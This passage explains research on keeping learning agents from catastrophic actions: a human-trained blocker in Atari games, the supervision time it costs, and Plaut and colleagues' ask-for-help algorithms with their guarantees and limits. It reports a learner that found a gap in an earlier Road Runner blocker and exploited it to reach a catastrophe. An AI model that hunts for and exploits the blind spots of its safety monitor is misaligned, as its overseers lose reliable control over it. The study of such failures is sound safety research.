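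Atari games have no real disasters, so the researchers labelled some events catastrophic: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. They chose events that a last-moment change of action could prevent, so the person needed no skill at the game, but many dangers on the road cannot be prevented that late.

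Without supervision, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames. A learner that gains from a catastrophe will in effect search for the blocker's mistakes. An earlier Road Runner blocker seemed to work until the learner had played 16 million frames and found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, a position that looked unlike the blocker's training examples.

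The researchers also tested penalties without blocking. The learner caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but it never stopped causing them. To find out why, they measured how often a trained Pong player attempted a catastrophic action. It did so about 12 times per 1,000 games while it was still learning. When they switched off both further learning and the randomness in its choices, it made no attempts. Switching off only the randomness did not help. The player's probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3 because it was forgetting what it had learned. Rare dangers are hard to retain as well as to learn because a player that avoids them no longer meets examples of them, and later training gradually overwrites what it learned.

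The cost in human time is

$$\text{time}=\text{time per decision}\times\frac{\text{decisions watched}}{\text{catastrophes attempted}}\times\text{catastrophes needed}$$

In Pong, each decision took 0.8 seconds, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in 166 decisions, and the blocker needed 120 examples, so collecting them took about four and a half hours. A learner that had already learned to avoid catastrophes would attempt one only once in about 100,000 decisions, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated that it would take at least a year.

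By the same formula, if a fairly good learner driving a car attempts something catastrophic once in 1,000 hours, collecting 120 examples takes 120,000 hours of supervision, or about 60 years of full-time work. A modern network might need fewer examples, but each one would still take 1,000 hours to collect.

Saunders and colleagues suggest a gate that calls the supervisor only when the learner reaches a new situation. This works only if the gate detects every new danger.

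### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when such a scheme can come with a guarantee. The learner has a single run of H decisions and nobody resets it after a mistake. At each decision it either acts or asks the expert, who shows the right action before anything happens. Let p<sub>t</sub>(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t. The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities, and the learner's *regret* is how far it falls short of the expert:

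$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}p_t\big(s_t,\pi^*(s_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{H}p_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The aim is for regret to approach zero as H grows, while the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help also approaches zero. The usual standard in learning theory, a small average loss per decision, is too weak here. A learner that adds a 0.01% risk of disaster to each decision meets that standard, but has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster over 10,000 decisions.

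The learner never observes these probabilities, so it needs some way to apply the expert's answers elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an answer from a similar state is nearly as safe as the right one:

$$\Big|\,p_t\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)-p_t\big(s,\pi^*(s')\big)\Big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here L is a constant and the right-hand side grows with the distance between the two states.

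This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose every state is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, and knowing which one does not help in any other section. With L = 1, a wrong action adds a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. Over a million decisions, a learner that asks 1,000 times leaves at least nine in ten sections unexplored. It guesses in those sections and is wrong half the time, or about 450,000 times in all. Its chance of survival is roughly 1 in 80,000, although the expert is never in danger. Plaut and colleagues prove that for every learner whose share of questions approaches zero, there is a task like this in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as the run gets longer.

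The guarantee requires the expert's policy to come from a known family that is simple enough to learn in ordinary circumstances. An example is "brake when the gap is shorter than some fixed distance", where only the distance is unknown. For that family, the states must also be spread out to some degree, so that they can't all fall right beside the unknown distance. The learner then works as follows:

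1. It keeps a weight for each policy the expert might be following, and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked and the expert chose that same action.
3. If even that state is further away than a limit d, it asks the expert and does as the expert does. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. At a few random moments it asks anyway, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered wrongly.

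The random questions limit how many wrong actions the learner takes, and the distance limit keeps the added risk of each one below Ld. If the learner takes 50 wrong actions in a run and Ld is 0.0001, the total added risk is at most 0.5%. With a suitable d, both this total and the share of decisions on which the learner asks shrink towards zero as the run gets longer.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to tasks with rewards, where a learner can avoid catastrophe and still perform badly. In one example, the learner first chooses between two doors, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Without help, it can't know which to open. Some earlier theory would still count a learner behind the bad door as successful, because it does as well as anyone could from there. The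 new guarantee compares the learner's total reward with what the expert would have earned from the same start, so it includes the full loss from choosing the wrong door. The learner's average shortfall per decision approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help.

This result weakens the claim that a learner must experience outcomes. The algorithm never sees a reward or a crash, and it copes with irreversible dangers through expert guidance alone. The expert gives this guidance when a danger arises, so nobody has to record every danger in advance. In the fog example, the learner would notice that fog is new and ask about the headlights. But the guarantee is only that the learner will perform nearly as well as the expert. Reward could still help where the expert responds badly, as most drivers would to the loose wheel.

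The number of questions is the main practical obstacle. If n numbers describe each state, the share of decisions on which the learner asks is, with constants dropped, about

$$H^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

With a million decisions, this is about 3% for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. Getting it down to 1% for n = 10 would take 10<sup>44</sup> decisions. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers.

The theory also assumes that the learner measures the similarity of states perfectly. Two street scenes can differ by a few dozen pixels even though only one contains a child, so a useful measure has to treat them as very different. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The expert must also answer before the learner acts, but a car in fast traffic can't wait for an answer.

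Plaut and colleagues' learner queries the expert so often partly because it starts with no knowledge. They suggest giving it a set of recordings first, so that it would need the expert's answers mainly in states the recordings miss.
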